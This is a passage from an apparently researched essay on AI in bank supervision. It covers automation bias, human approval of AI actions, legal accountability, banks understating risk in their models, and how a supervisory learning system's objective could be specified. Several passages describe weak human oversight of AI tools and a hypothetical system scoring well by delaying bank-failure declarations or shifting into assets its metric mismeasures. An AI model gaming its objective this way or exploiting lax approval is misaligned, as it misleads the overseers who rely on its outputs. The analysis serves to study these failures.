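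Some of the physicians had to form their own view before seeing the system's answer, a common proposal for preventing over-reliance. It did not improve their performance. In the last stage they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the system's answer first. This is evidence against using the method to correct individual decisions, but it doesn't rule out using independent judgements to monitor the system, because the authority would compare the two sets of answers instead of relying on each person to notice problems.

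The study also shows that human review can reduce accuracy. When the system was right 90% of the time, the physicians would have done better to accept every answer. When it was always wrong, they corrected more than half of the cases. If those were the only two situations, human review would improve overall accuracy only if the system failed completely more than about 13% of the time. But some supervisory errors do far more harm than others. Preventing one order that would close a sound bank might justify many small mistakes, so human review could be worthwhile even with a much more reliable system.

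The physicians were doing a single laboratory task, 38% of them were still in training, and the system failed more abruptly than most real ones would. A supervisor also has colleagues and more time, and a bank will complain about a wrong order. But the bank is unlikely to complain if the system wrongly decides that the bank needs no more capital.

Figures from software development also suggest that human approval can be a weak safeguard. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, asks users for permission before taking certain actions. According to *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless, users approved 97% of these requests. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. Most requests are presumably harmless, so the 97% approval rate isn't alarming in itself, but the 13.6% detection rate is. Anthropic published the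 figures when it made automatic mode the default, so it had a reason to favour the automated check. Users who approve commands on their own computers may also be less careful than public officials.

If the comparison holds up elsewhere, it is awkward for authorities that want a person to approve everything. *Unless* argues that people should decide in advance what the system may do, and that the software should enforce those limits. A supervisor might let a system send routine requests for information but give it no means of issuing a capital order. People would still make the important decision, but earlier and for many cases at once.

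### The ECB's safeguards

Machado acknowledged most of these dangers, including that people might start to accept AI's output routinely and eventually lose the ability to challenge it. The ECB is responding with training, groups in which developers share good practice, "sandboxes" for safe experimentation, and a culture in which colleagues challenge each other. To deal with false statements by language models, it ties its tools to authoritative sources and wants users to be able to reach the evidence in one click. Its tools must be able to show their reasoning. Every use of AI, including a prototype, needs an internal operational risk assessment.

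Machado also worried that AI would end up assessing text that other AI had written, and wanted supervisors to sample raw data and check what a bank says about itself against independent indicators.

Machado reported no measurements of how well these safeguards work, and some probably work much better than others. A link to the source helps a supervisor catch an invented figure if the supervisor clicks on it, but it doesn't help with a passage the summary left out. Sampling raw data could catch omissions, because the tool doesn't choose what the supervisor reads.

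Training has to counter the effects of using AI every day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it, and that developers leave almost all oversight to users. They want AI systems to be designed to support critical judgement, and they want the organisations using them to counteract the loss of skill. Their position paper draws on earlier research on automation, so it doesn't estimate how fast bank supervisors would lose their skills. Regulators seem less worried than the firms they regulate. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 42% of regulators were concerned about the loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting", compared with 60% of traditional financial institutions.

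An authority could test its safeguards by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many its staff caught. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto baggage inspectors' screens. If supervisors caught seven out of 50, the authority would know that its human decisions were mostly a formality, whatever its policy. It would need a way to withdraw the planted recommendations before they reached a bank.

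### Reasons and appeals

A bank has little chance of challenging a decision if nobody can say why the supervisor made it. In EU law, the right to good administration requires authorities such as the ECB to give reasons for their decisions. Azzutti and Magalhães Batista, in *Challenges for AI-Enhanced Banking Supervision*, argue that these reasons make a decision intelligible and open to challenge and review. A bank can ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review to review a decision, and can also challenge it in the EU's courts.

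If the ECB orders a bank to raise €1bn in capital because a system has given the bank a risk score of 0.83, the bank can do little to challenge the score. But if the ECB says that the bank's loans to property developers have tripled and that its stress tests assume only a mild fall in property prices, the bank can answer with better figures or a harsher test.

A language model can easily write a paragraph of reasons for an order, but those reasons may have nothing to do with how the system arrived at the score. The supervisor who signs the order should therefore check whether the stated reasons would justify it on their own. If they would, the origin of the idea matters less, but otherwise the authority is relying on the score and should not present the stated reasons as its basis for the order.

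American courts can also set aside an agency's action as arbitrary if the agency has not explained it properly, and they generally judge the action by the reasons the agency gave at the time. Under a 1994 law, the federal banking agencies must let banks appeal important supervisory decisions, including their ratings. An appeal gives a bank little protection if the second reviewer simply runs the same system again.

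### Limits on delegating public power

The legal limits on delegation come from cases about organisations and people. In *Meroni* (1958), the European Court of Justice ruled that a European authority could delegate clearly defined tasks to an outside body, but not wide discretion over policy. American agencies can usually delegate decisions to their own staff, but generally need Congress's permission to delegate them to outsiders. Software that an authority runs itself is neither staff nor an outside body, so these cases don't directly establish what it may decide. By analogy, an authority could more easily defend using software to apply a lending limit than to choose how much capital a troubled bank must raise.

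A model that another company supplies and can change looks more like an outside party. In the Cambridge survey, 65% of regulators had built internal workflows on external models.

European data protection law comes closer to Danielsson and Uthemann's argument. It restricts significant decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a person's credit score could be such a decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. So a decision can count as automated even when a human is involved at the end. The law protects people rather than banks, but supervisors make decisions about people when they approve or reject a bank's managers.

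Azzutti and Magalhães Batista would regulate supervisors' own AI according to its use, the type of data it handles, its autonomy and its opacity. Tools that collect and organise data would face light requirements. Tools that make recommendations to help experts decide, or that process personal data for a decision, would need an impact assessment, transparency and a human in the loop. Their scheme would ban systems that users can't meaningfully control or understand. Machado said that most of the ECB's uses fall outside the highest risk categories of the EU's AI Act. Under Azzutti and Magalhães Batista's scheme, Heimdall might still need the stricter safeguards, because it handles personal data and helps a supervisor judge whether someone is fit to run a bank.

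### Who answers for a wrong output

The authority is legally responsible for its decisions, whatever software it used to prepare them. But a bank harmed by a mistake often can't recover its losses, because many countries protect supervisors from claims for damages if they acted in good faith. In practice, staff answer to the people who run the authority, who answer to a parliament or government.

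Responsibility can easily become unclear inside the authority. One person may choose the model, another may write its instructions, and a third may sign the order after reading it for two minutes. Keeping a human in the loop lets the authority name someone as responsible for the order, but that person may have had the least influence over the result.

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered overall accountability more important than keeping a human in the loop. An authority could apply this to its own systems by naming an official who answers for everything a system does, including the cases that no one reviewed. That official would have a strong reason to test the system and limit its powers. Naming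 an official would also make delegation easier to defend, because the system could settle ordinary cases while the public still had someone to hold responsible.

### The OCC's standard for oversight

The OCC's warning about reviewers who just click "approve" comes from a framework it published in November 2026, which covers banks' AI, not the OCC's own. According to *Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced it, the framework helps examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence" in their normal business. Federal agencies now use this term for AI, following an executive order. The framework creates no new requirements, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it.

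The OCC's supervisory framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene in practice. The level of human involvement can depend on how serious the consequences would be, how autonomous the system is, whether the action can be reversed, and how many cases there are.

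A reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, change or stop what the system does, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig adds in a summary that large numbers of approvals, or too little time to step in, may undermine oversight.

The framework also sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. The OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). A system that recommended capital orders would presumably also belong near the top, since one order can affect a whole bank and its borrowers.

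Supervisors could apply the same four conditions to themselves. Take the supervisor who receives a recommendation that a bank raise €1bn.

- Expertise: could this person have judged the bank's property loans without the system? Someone who joined after the system arrived may never have done so.
- Information: can the supervisor see the loan data and the evidence against the recommendation, or only the system's summary?
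- Authority: may the supervisor reject the recommendation without asking a superior, and has anyone done so recently?
- Capacity: how long does the supervisor have? At 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, each gets two minutes and 24 seconds.

The British Parliament's human rights committee took a similar line in September 2026, saying that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop was not enough and that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that the reviewer must have real power to act on that view in the time available. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, also wants the person affected to be able to contest the result. Being able to contest it matters for banks because a supervisor could meet all four of the OCC's conditions and still be wrong.

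The ECB could apply to itself some of the demands it makes of banks. Montagner said that banks could not rely on initial testing and needed continuous monitoring and human accountability for AI-driven decisions for as long as a system was running. The ECB's assessment of each new tool is a start, but a tool's effect on its users may appear only after years of use.

The OCC has had at least one occasion to apply the standard to its own work. Legal 500 reports that the agency prepared the framework "with the assistance of SI", so its staff were reviewing AI output.

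Meeting the standard takes a lot of staff time. In the example of 4,000 banks, spending four hours on each of the 234 alarms would take 117 working days. If the system ran every month, the authority would need about six people working on alarms full-time. An authority that can't afford them could have its staff approve everything quickly, or it could have them review the serious cases properly and openly let the system settle the small ones, with limits on what it may do and an easy appeal. The second option formally delegates more, but it probably leaves people with more control over the decisions that could bring down a bank.

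## Do risk ratings stay accurate when capital depends on them?

Supervisors and the systems that alert them work mostly from figures that other people supply. Banks estimate how likely their own borrowers are to default, companies that sell bonds pay the agencies that rate those bonds, and examiners grade banks they may have supervised for years. Banks, rating agencies and examiners can all have reasons to prefer a reassuring figure. Economists have tested how much this affects the figures, often with confidential data on individual loans.

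An estimate can understate a bank's risk for three reasons that are hard to tell apart. The bank may have made an honest error, for example by fitting its model to ten good years. It may have biased the estimate by choosing whichever data, method or judgement gave the lowest capital requirement. Or the estimate may be accurate for the risks it covers, while the bank has moved into assets that carry other risks. More data would reduce honest error but not bias, and an auditor who checked every estimate would still miss a risk that nobody had asked the bank to estimate.

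Honest errors should be about as common at well-capitalised banks as at weak ones, whereas deliberate understatement of risk should be worst where a lower risk estimate benefits the bank most. Most of the studies therefore compare banks or loans for which that benefit differs.

### German estimates and actual defaults

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's register of loans of €1.5m or more, from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the internal ratings-based approach. Supervisors approved these banks' models one portfolio at a time, usually over about five years. In the meantime, the banks reported a probability of default (PD) even for loans whose models were not yet approved, where it did not affect capital requirements. So two banks could estimate the same company's PD in the same year, but only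 one could hold less capital by reporting a low figure.

For the same company in the same year, the estimated probability of default (PD) was 22% to 29% lower when the capital requirement depended on it. Correcting that gap at the median PD of 0.38% would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Companies in the approved portfolios also defaulted slightly more often than those in the other portfolios, although the banks had given them lower PDs on average.

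Behn and colleagues then sorted the loans in approved portfolios into four equal groups by reported PD.

| Reported PD | Actual defaults ÷ reported PD | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, from reported PDs | The same, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

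If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7bn more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. This figure includes every kind of error, while the comparison within the same company isolates the effect of the capital rule, which is much smaller. Sorting by reported PD also exaggerates the problem at the safe end, because the lowest estimates in any noisy set tend to be too low. But noise alone would make the highest estimates too high, and those were also too low.

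Several results suggest shading. Banks with less capital gave the same company lower PDs than banks with more. The banks also charged higher interest on loans in approved portfolios, even to the same company, so they may have known that these loans were riskier than the PDs implied. (The register doesn't record interest rates, so the researchers had to work them out from repayments and company accounts, for a small part of the sample.)

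Most of the gap came from new loans rather than from banks lowering their existing customers' PDs once a model was approved. PDs for loans made in the 12 months after the 2007 reform underestimated defaults in 2009 by 0.8 percentage points more than PDs for loans made in the 12 months before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a company's managers. A supervisor would have trouble proving that a loan officer left out such a doubt.

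Behn and colleagues also consider a more innocent explanation, that the most optimistic bank tends to win the loan. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a company's PD at 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.2%. The first bank offers the best terms and wins the loan, so the register shows 0.8%. They can't rule this out, but a bank that won customers through optimism should have charged them less interest, not more. Their study is probably the best evidence of shading in banks' credit models, though it covers one country over five years that included a severe recession.

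### Several banks, one loan

When several American banks share a large loan, each has to estimate the same borrower's probability of default (PD). Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates of 15 banks on nearly 15,000 such loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's PDs were on average 25% below the median for the same loans, and another's were 69% above it.

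Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default (PDs). A Tier 1 ratio (stronger forms of capital divided by risk-weighted assets) one percentage point lower was associated with a PD about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, PDs differed between banks by up to one percentage point, enough to raise a typical portfolio's Tier 1 ratio by up to a third.

Plosser and Santos found that when a bank's capital ratio fell, its estimated probabilities of default (PDs) fell relative to other banks'. They followed each bank over time because banks with little capital might simply be bolder and see less risk everywhere. The link was stronger for privately owned borrowers, whose PDs are harder to check against public information. PDs from weakly capitalised banks also explained less of the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that the banks left some of what they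 knew out of the estimates.

The study has no data on defaults, so it can show that a bank's estimate was lower than its peers' but not that the estimate was wrong. Some of the banks were also still on a trial run, when the estimates did not yet set their capital, so they had a weaker reason to prefer a favourable model.

The German and American studies differ on where banks understate risk most. Behn and colleagues found the largest gaps for the safest borrowers, and reason that a small cut in PD saves the most capital on those loans. Plosser and Santos found that weakly capitalised banks understated risk more for riskier borrowers, and reason that a riskier borrower's PD has to fall further to save the same amount of capital. Both arguments rely on the same curve in the Basel formula. The results differ partly because one is measured in proportions and the other in percentage points. But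 if the theory can explain either pattern, finding one of them is only weak evidence for it.

Banks can differ widely in their risk estimates without shading them. Firestone and Rezende (2013) compared nine large American banks and found that only a few set systematically high or low default probabilities, but many differed systematically in their estimates of loss given default. For an identical portfolio, the bank with the highest loss estimates would need twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest. These differences can be honest, because some banks are better at recovering money from borrowers who default. Plosser and Santos found no link between a bank's loss estimates and how much capital it had.

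### Risk weights after supervisors approve a model

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. Once a supervisor approved a bank's models, the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets fell by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of 51.5%. This raised the average bank's capital ratio from about 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital.

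Mariathasan and Merrouche argue that safer lending and better risk measurement, the results the Basel Committee wanted, can't fully explain this fall. The fall was concentrated among weakly capitalised banks. It was larger where one supervisor oversaw many banks with internal models, and smaller in countries with strong rules on external audit, which would probably not affect honest modelling mistakes.

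They also looked at banks that later failed or needed a rescue. Before the trouble, average risk weights rose at the banks without approved models, as one would expect, but fell at weakly capitalised banks with approved models.

The study's weak point is its data, because published accounts contain little detail about the kinds of loans a bank holds. Only 148 yearly observations had enough detail to control for the mix of loans. In that smaller sample the overall fall was no longer statistically significant, though the result for weakly capitalised banks still held. The study is therefore better evidence of which banks' risk weights fell the most than of how much of the fall was shading.

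### Trading losses and value-at-risk

Shading is easier to test in trading, because a bank reports a value-at-risk figure and then makes or loses money within days. At the 99% level, losses should exceed the figure on one trading day in a hundred, or about 0.63 days a quarter. Regulators count these days, which are called exceptions. Under the rules of the period, they set a bank's capital by multiplying its value-at-risk by three, or by up to four if it had five or more exceptions in a year.

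Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the expected number. But the average was 0.09 before the crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. The banks therefore overstated their risk in quiet years, which would not have happened if they had consistently understated it. Much of the increase during the crisis may have been unintentional error, because the banks' models were slow to adapt.

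To separate shading from honest error, Begley and colleagues examined what happened after a bank lost capital, controlling for each bank's usual accuracy and that quarter's market conditions. A one-standard-deviation fall in equity was associated with 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Honest error could explain this only if a bank's models got worse just after it lost capital.

They also compared banks on either side of the penalty's threshold. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a strong reason to be careful, because a fifth brings closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank with five already faces much of that penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. The comparison relies on model quality not changing sharply between four exceptions and five. That seems reasonable, but exceptions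 come in clusters, so a bank with five may also just be having a worse year.

A bank can get a lower figure without breaking any rule. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, recorded the methods that 17 large banks disclosed between 2002 and 2019 and looked at three choices that the rules left open.

| More conservative choice | Alternative | Effect on reported risk |
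|---|---|---|
| Simulate many random scenarios | Mostly replay past price changes | about +10% |
| Scale up a one-day estimate to ten days | Estimate ten days directly | about +13% |
| Use more than the minimum year of past data | Use the minimum | about +50% |

Banks with little equity were about 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. Outside volatile periods, the softer methods did not lead to frequent exceptions, so the penalty rarely applied. In the version accepted for publication in 2026, Merrouche and colleagues add that banks with a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less. The banks chose their own methods, so other differences between them could explain part of these effects.

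### JPMorgan's new model

By January 2012, Bruno Iksil, a London trader in JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office, had built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The office exceeded its value-at-risk limit for four days in a row that month, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. On 30 January the office switched to a new model, and its reported risk fell by about half. The bank later found that it had not implemented the model properly and went back to the old one. It lost about $6bn on the positions.

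In its own report, JPMorgan put part of the blame on a spreadsheet, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). To measure how much a rate had moved, one formula divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. This halved the measured volatility. For a rise from 4% to 5%, the formula gave 11% instead of 22%.

In a passage quoted by Common Dreams' *Report Reveals JP Morgan Lying Scheming Rogue Trader Quelle Surprise* (2013), Senate investigators describe staff who attacked the risk measures as too conservative, and an alternative model that the office "hurriedly adopted" while it was over its limit. The trade article *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit* reports that the office was also trying to reduce its risk-weighted assets.

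Both accounts can be true without anyone having planned the spreadsheet mistake. If the mistake had doubled the reported risk, the traders would have looked for it at once. Instead, it brought them back under their limit, so they had no reason to look. Honest errors that reduce required capital may therefore last longer than those that increase it, which would make a bank's risk figures too low even if no one deliberately lowered them.

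### Better lending and closer checks

Defenders of internal models can point to the same German data. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability* reports that banks with internal models matched their lending to estimated PDs more closely than other banks did. Behn and colleagues found that these banks increased lending by about 9% relative to banks on the standard approach, especially to companies with low PDs. The Basel Committee had wanted banks to favour safer borrowers, but banks underestimated defaults most among the borrowers they rated safest.

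The approved models were also better than the models awaiting approval at distinguishing companies that later defaulted from those that did not. A model can rank borrowers well and still set all the PDs too low. If low PDs are the main problem, supervisors could keep the ranking and raise the PDs, for example with minimum default rates like those in Aikman and colleagues' simulation.

In another version of their study, Mariathasan and Merrouche found that risk-based ratios under Basel II predicted bank failures better than the leverage ratio when the risk of a crisis was low, but less reliably when it was high. Modelled risk weights therefore contain useful information, but less of it in the conditions banks hold capital for.

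An understated PD is hard to detect from a single bank's defaults. Suppose a bank reports a PD of 0.5% for 1,000 companies whose true PD is 0.65%, an understatement of about the size found in Germany. The supervisor expects five defaults in a year and should get six or seven. If defaults are independent, a supervisor who wants less than a 1-in-20 chance of wrongly accusing an accurate bank has to wait for ten defaults in a year, and would catch this bank in only about one year in eight. With a hundred such portfolios, the supervisor would expect 500 defaults and see about 650, a gap that would be hard to attribute to chance. Behn and colleagues similarly explain that they could find a bias German supervisors had missed because the supervisors examined models one at a time.

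This is an argument for software that looks at all the portfolios together. The software could be fairly simple, but it would need the right data. German supervisors, for instance, could not see the interest rates on loans, which provided some of the best evidence of shading.

The ECB has since examined banks' models more closely in its Targeted Review of Internal Models, which took several years and included about 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. By the time the review finished in 2021, its corrections had added about €275bn, or 12%, to the banks' risk-weighted assets. The size of the increase suggests that supervisors had earlier approved models with substantial faults, but it doesn't show how many of those faults were deliberate.

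Regulators can also check ratings by giving every bank the same hypothetical portfolio to assess. When the Basel Committee did this in 2013, it found that differences in modelling could move a bank's capital ratio by up to two percentage points either way from a benchmark of 10%, though most banks were within one point. It also estimated that up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights between banks came from real differences in what they held, so critics who compare raw averages tend to overstate the effect of modelling.

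Banks may learn to pass this test too. Plosser and Santos warn that a bank being compared with others might report what it expects them to report instead of what it believes. Mariathasan and colleagues' data also fit other recent evidence that banks' modelling choices are becoming more alike. If every bank reports the same PD for a company, the supervisor will see no outliers, even if that PD is wrong.

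Supervisors may not want to find a problem. In 2011 the European Banking Authority told large banks to raise their capital ratios. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* reports that banks substantially inflated their regulatory capital by reducing the deductions from it, without a matching rise in book equity or fall in risk. The inflation varied a lot between countries, which suggests that some national authorities allowed it.

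### Ratings that the issuer pays for

Some capital rules use credit rating agencies' grades instead of the banks' own estimates. The agencies don't have to meet the bank's capital requirement, but the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating and can often choose which agency to hire.

This mattered most in structured credit before 2008. In a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), the issuer pools bonds or loans and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after the tranches below it are wiped out, so a pool of mediocre loans can support a large tranche rated AAA, the top rating. The issuer can adjust the pool and the tranche sizes until it gets the rating it wants, which an ordinary company cannot easily do.

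Capital rules increased the demand for AAA tranches. Under American rules from 2001, a bank needed $4m of capital for $100m of ordinary home mortgages, but only $1.6m for $100m of AAA securities backed by similar mortgages. The lower requirement made sense if the rating was right, because other investors would bear the first losses. But a wrong rating would leave banks all over the world with too little capital against the same kind of asset.

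Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the AAA tranches that a leading agency approved for 916 CDOs with the sizes its main model implied. The agency often allowed larger tranches than the model did. The likely factors explained these adjustments poorly, but CDOs with smaller AAA tranches under the model received larger adjustments. The CDOs with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Before April 2007, 91% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down. After accounting for both the adjustments and the looser default standard, Griffin and Tang estimated that the average AAA tranche had the protection appropriate to a BBB rating.

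The tranches that received adjustments did worse afterwards, which should not have happened if the adjustments had reflected good information that the model lacked. This is strong evidence that judgement made the ratings less accurate. It is weaker evidence of motive, since the researchers could not observe why an analyst made an adjustment. The model also contained an error, which may have been honest. It relied on estimates of how often loans default together, and there was no recent nationwide fall in house prices to base them on.

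Ratings can also fail when they are accurate. Two pools of bonds can both lose an average of 1% a year to defaults, even if one loses about 1% every year and the other loses nothing for nine years and then 10% in the tenth, during a recession. A rating based on the average chance of default gives both pools the same grade and the same capital requirement. Investors dislike losses in a recession, so the second pool has to pay more interest, and a bank that wants the highest return for its capital will buy it.

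Iannotta, Pennacchi and Santos (2018) found that banks do behave like this. Loans and bonds with more of this recession risk paid more interest than others with the same rating, and banks with less capital chose shared loans that had more of it, which they could do without misreporting anything. Of all the studies, this one shows most directly that banks move into risk that the measure misses.

### After the United States removed ratings

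The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. The banking agencies replaced them with cruder categories and formulas, including a flat 100% risk weight for most loans to companies.

The clearest test of what happens without ratings comes from insurance. In 2009, state insurance regulators began to replace ratings in setting capital requirements for mortgage-backed securities, and hired financial firms to estimate each security's expected losses instead. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, found that insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets. This effect was strongest among the insurers that were shortest of capital. Insurers also displaced other investors in new, riskier mortgage securities.

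Capital was too low because the regulators used the new measure to set capital for only the losses the firms expected, with no buffer for unexpected losses, which the Basel formula is meant to cover. So regulators can remove a conflict of interest from a risk measure and still require too little capital if they connect the measure to the requirement badly. The results are for insurers, which don't face runs in the way banks do, so the effect on banks might differ.

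### Grades from examiners

CAMELS grades are harder for banks to manipulate, because examiners can ask questions and look at files. But bankers still care about the consequences of these grades, which can influence enforcement, mergers, and how closely supervisors watch a bank (Hall, 2026, *FFIEC proposes first major CAMELS overhaul in 30 years*).

Examiners' grades predict bank failure, but they go out of date. Cole and Gunther's *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998) compared them with a statistical model built on public accounts. If examiners had not visited a bank for more than two quarters, the model usually predicted its survival better than the grade did. A fresh grade includes information that isn't in the accounts, but a bank's finances can change before examiners return.

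A grade also depends on who gives it. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare their grades for the same bank. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported more bad loans under federal supervision. Because the schedule determines which supervisor examines a bank, the banks' condition can't explain the gap. The state examiners may have been too lenient or the federal ones too harsh. Either way, a learning system trained on both sets of grades would learn a mixture of two standards.

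The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank is the best-known recent example of supervisory grades failing. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-dated bonds, mostly government-backed mortgage securities, which have low risk weights because they rarely default. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. By the end of that year, the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15bn less than their value on its balance sheet, and the group had about $16bn of equity. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42bn in a day.

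The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the case says that the bank "remained well-rated" while its condition got worse. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding on them until November 2022. They then planned to lower the related grade, but the bank failed before they did. They had lowered the management grade to 3 in the summer of 2022. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

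The bank moved into a risk that its capital ratio didn't cover, and the loss appeared in its published accounts. This didn't require anyone to falsify a risk weight.

In the United States, large banking groups get separate grades for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Until recently, a group with even one "deficient" grade no longer counted as well managed, which restricted its expansion. The Federal Reserve revised this system in November 2025, as Debevoise's *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) notes, and a group can now have one grade at the milder "deficient" level and still count as well managed. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had one such grade in 2022, for governance, so it would have counted as well managed under the new system.

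The CAMELS revision proposed in May 2026 goes in the same direction. It would end the special consideration that the management grade receives in the overall score, according to American Banker's *Regulators propose CAMELS rating overhaul*. A bank with strong finances and only weak or moderate concerns about its risk management should generally stay eligible for a good grade, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026). It would get an overall 3 for inadequate risk management only if the inadequacy created material financial risk.

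Supporters can argue that Silicon Valley Bank's examiners wrote dozens of findings but did not act on a publicly reported $15bn loss. Critics can answer that the examiners downgraded the bank's management before anything else. Cole and Gunther's results partly support the critics, because a statistical model can already track a bank's finances between examinations, and examiners add most where the accounts are least informative. If grades follow financial results more closely, they will be easier for software to predict, and supervisors will learn less from them beyond what they could have calculated themselves.

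## Can the regulator's objective be specified for a learning system?

The banks in these studies could gain by lowering measured risk without lowering actual risk. A supervisor's learning system can go wrong in the same way, because it is trained to improve whatever number its designers choose. Machado doubts that any number is suitable for supervision, and examining some candidates is a good way to test this claim.

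### Four candidate objectives

If an authority rewarded its system for keeping bank failures rare, the system could make every bank hold so much capital, and lend so little, that hardly any could fail. Households and companies would struggle to borrow, but the objective wouldn't measure that. A bank usually counts as failed only once the authority declares it, so a system with influence over that decision could score well more easily by delaying it. American regulators delayed such decisions in the 1980s, when they let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open. Many of these took bigger risks in the hope of recovering, and taxpayers eventually paid about $124bn.

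High capital ratios are no better as a target. The bank in the first example had €5bn of capital and €40bn of risk-weighted assets. It could double its ratio to 25% by raising another €5bn, or by replacing €20bn of its company loans with government bonds. The second is quicker, especially in a recession, when companies most need loans.

The authority could instead reward the system for agreeing with examiners' past grades. If examiners rate 95% of banks satisfactory, a system that passes every bank agrees with them 95% of the time and finds no weak banks. The designers can give weak banks more weight in the score, but a system that matched the examiners perfectly would still repeat their mistakes, including the good grades for Silicon Valley Bank. If examiners see the system's grade before choosing their own, some will copy it, so agreement will rise without the grades becoming more accurate.

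The lowest expected cost of crises is closer to what authorities want:

yearly cost = chance of a crisis × cost of a crisis + output lost through prevention

The typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, according to a database that Danielsson and Uthemann cite. Woods put the cost of a crisis at around 43% of GDP, so crises cost an average of 1% of GDP a year. A stricter capital rule that halved the chance of a crisis would therefore be worth 0.5% of GDP a year. If the rule also reduced output by 0.3%, by making loans more expensive, the system should adopt it. But if a crisis costs only 20% of GDP, because output recovers sooner, the rule is worth about 0.23% and the system should reject it.

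Better research could narrow the range for these costs, but it can't settle how much growth people should give up now to prevent a crisis decades away. Bailouts also require a value judgment. If the authority uses €10bn of public money to rescue a bank's bondholders, it transfers that money from taxpayers to bondholders. A system that counts only lost output would treat the transfer as free, and would recommend rescues so readily that bondholders stopped caring what banks did with their money. If the system instead counted every euro of public money as a loss, it might reject a rescue that would have prevented a recession. To set a figure in between, somebody has to decide whether a loss is worse when it falls on taxpayers, foreign investors, or pensioners whose fund owns the bonds.

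Governments often make these choices only during a crisis, and Danielsson and Uthemann add that lobbying also changes the aims of macroprudential policy between crises. If an authority fixed its system's objective in advance, ministers might overrule that objective during a crisis, when it mattered most.

### A bank with two assets

An objective can fail even when everyone agrees on the aim. Suppose a bank can hold two assets. Asset A has a risk weight of 100% and a tail loss (the loss in a very bad year) of 8 per 100. Asset B has a risk weight of 20% and a tail loss of 10 per 100. The bank starts with 50 of each. A system has to minimise risk-weighted assets while keeping total lending at 100, so that it can't succeed by reducing lending.

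| | 50 of each | All in B | All in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Tail loss | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Capital required, at 8% | 4.8 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Tail loss beyond capital | 4.2 | 8.4 | 0 |

The system moves everything into asset B. Measured risk falls by two-thirds, while the tail loss rises from 9 to 10 and the loss not covered by capital doubles. Every reported figure is accurate, and the only mistake is that the risk weights rank the assets in the wrong order.

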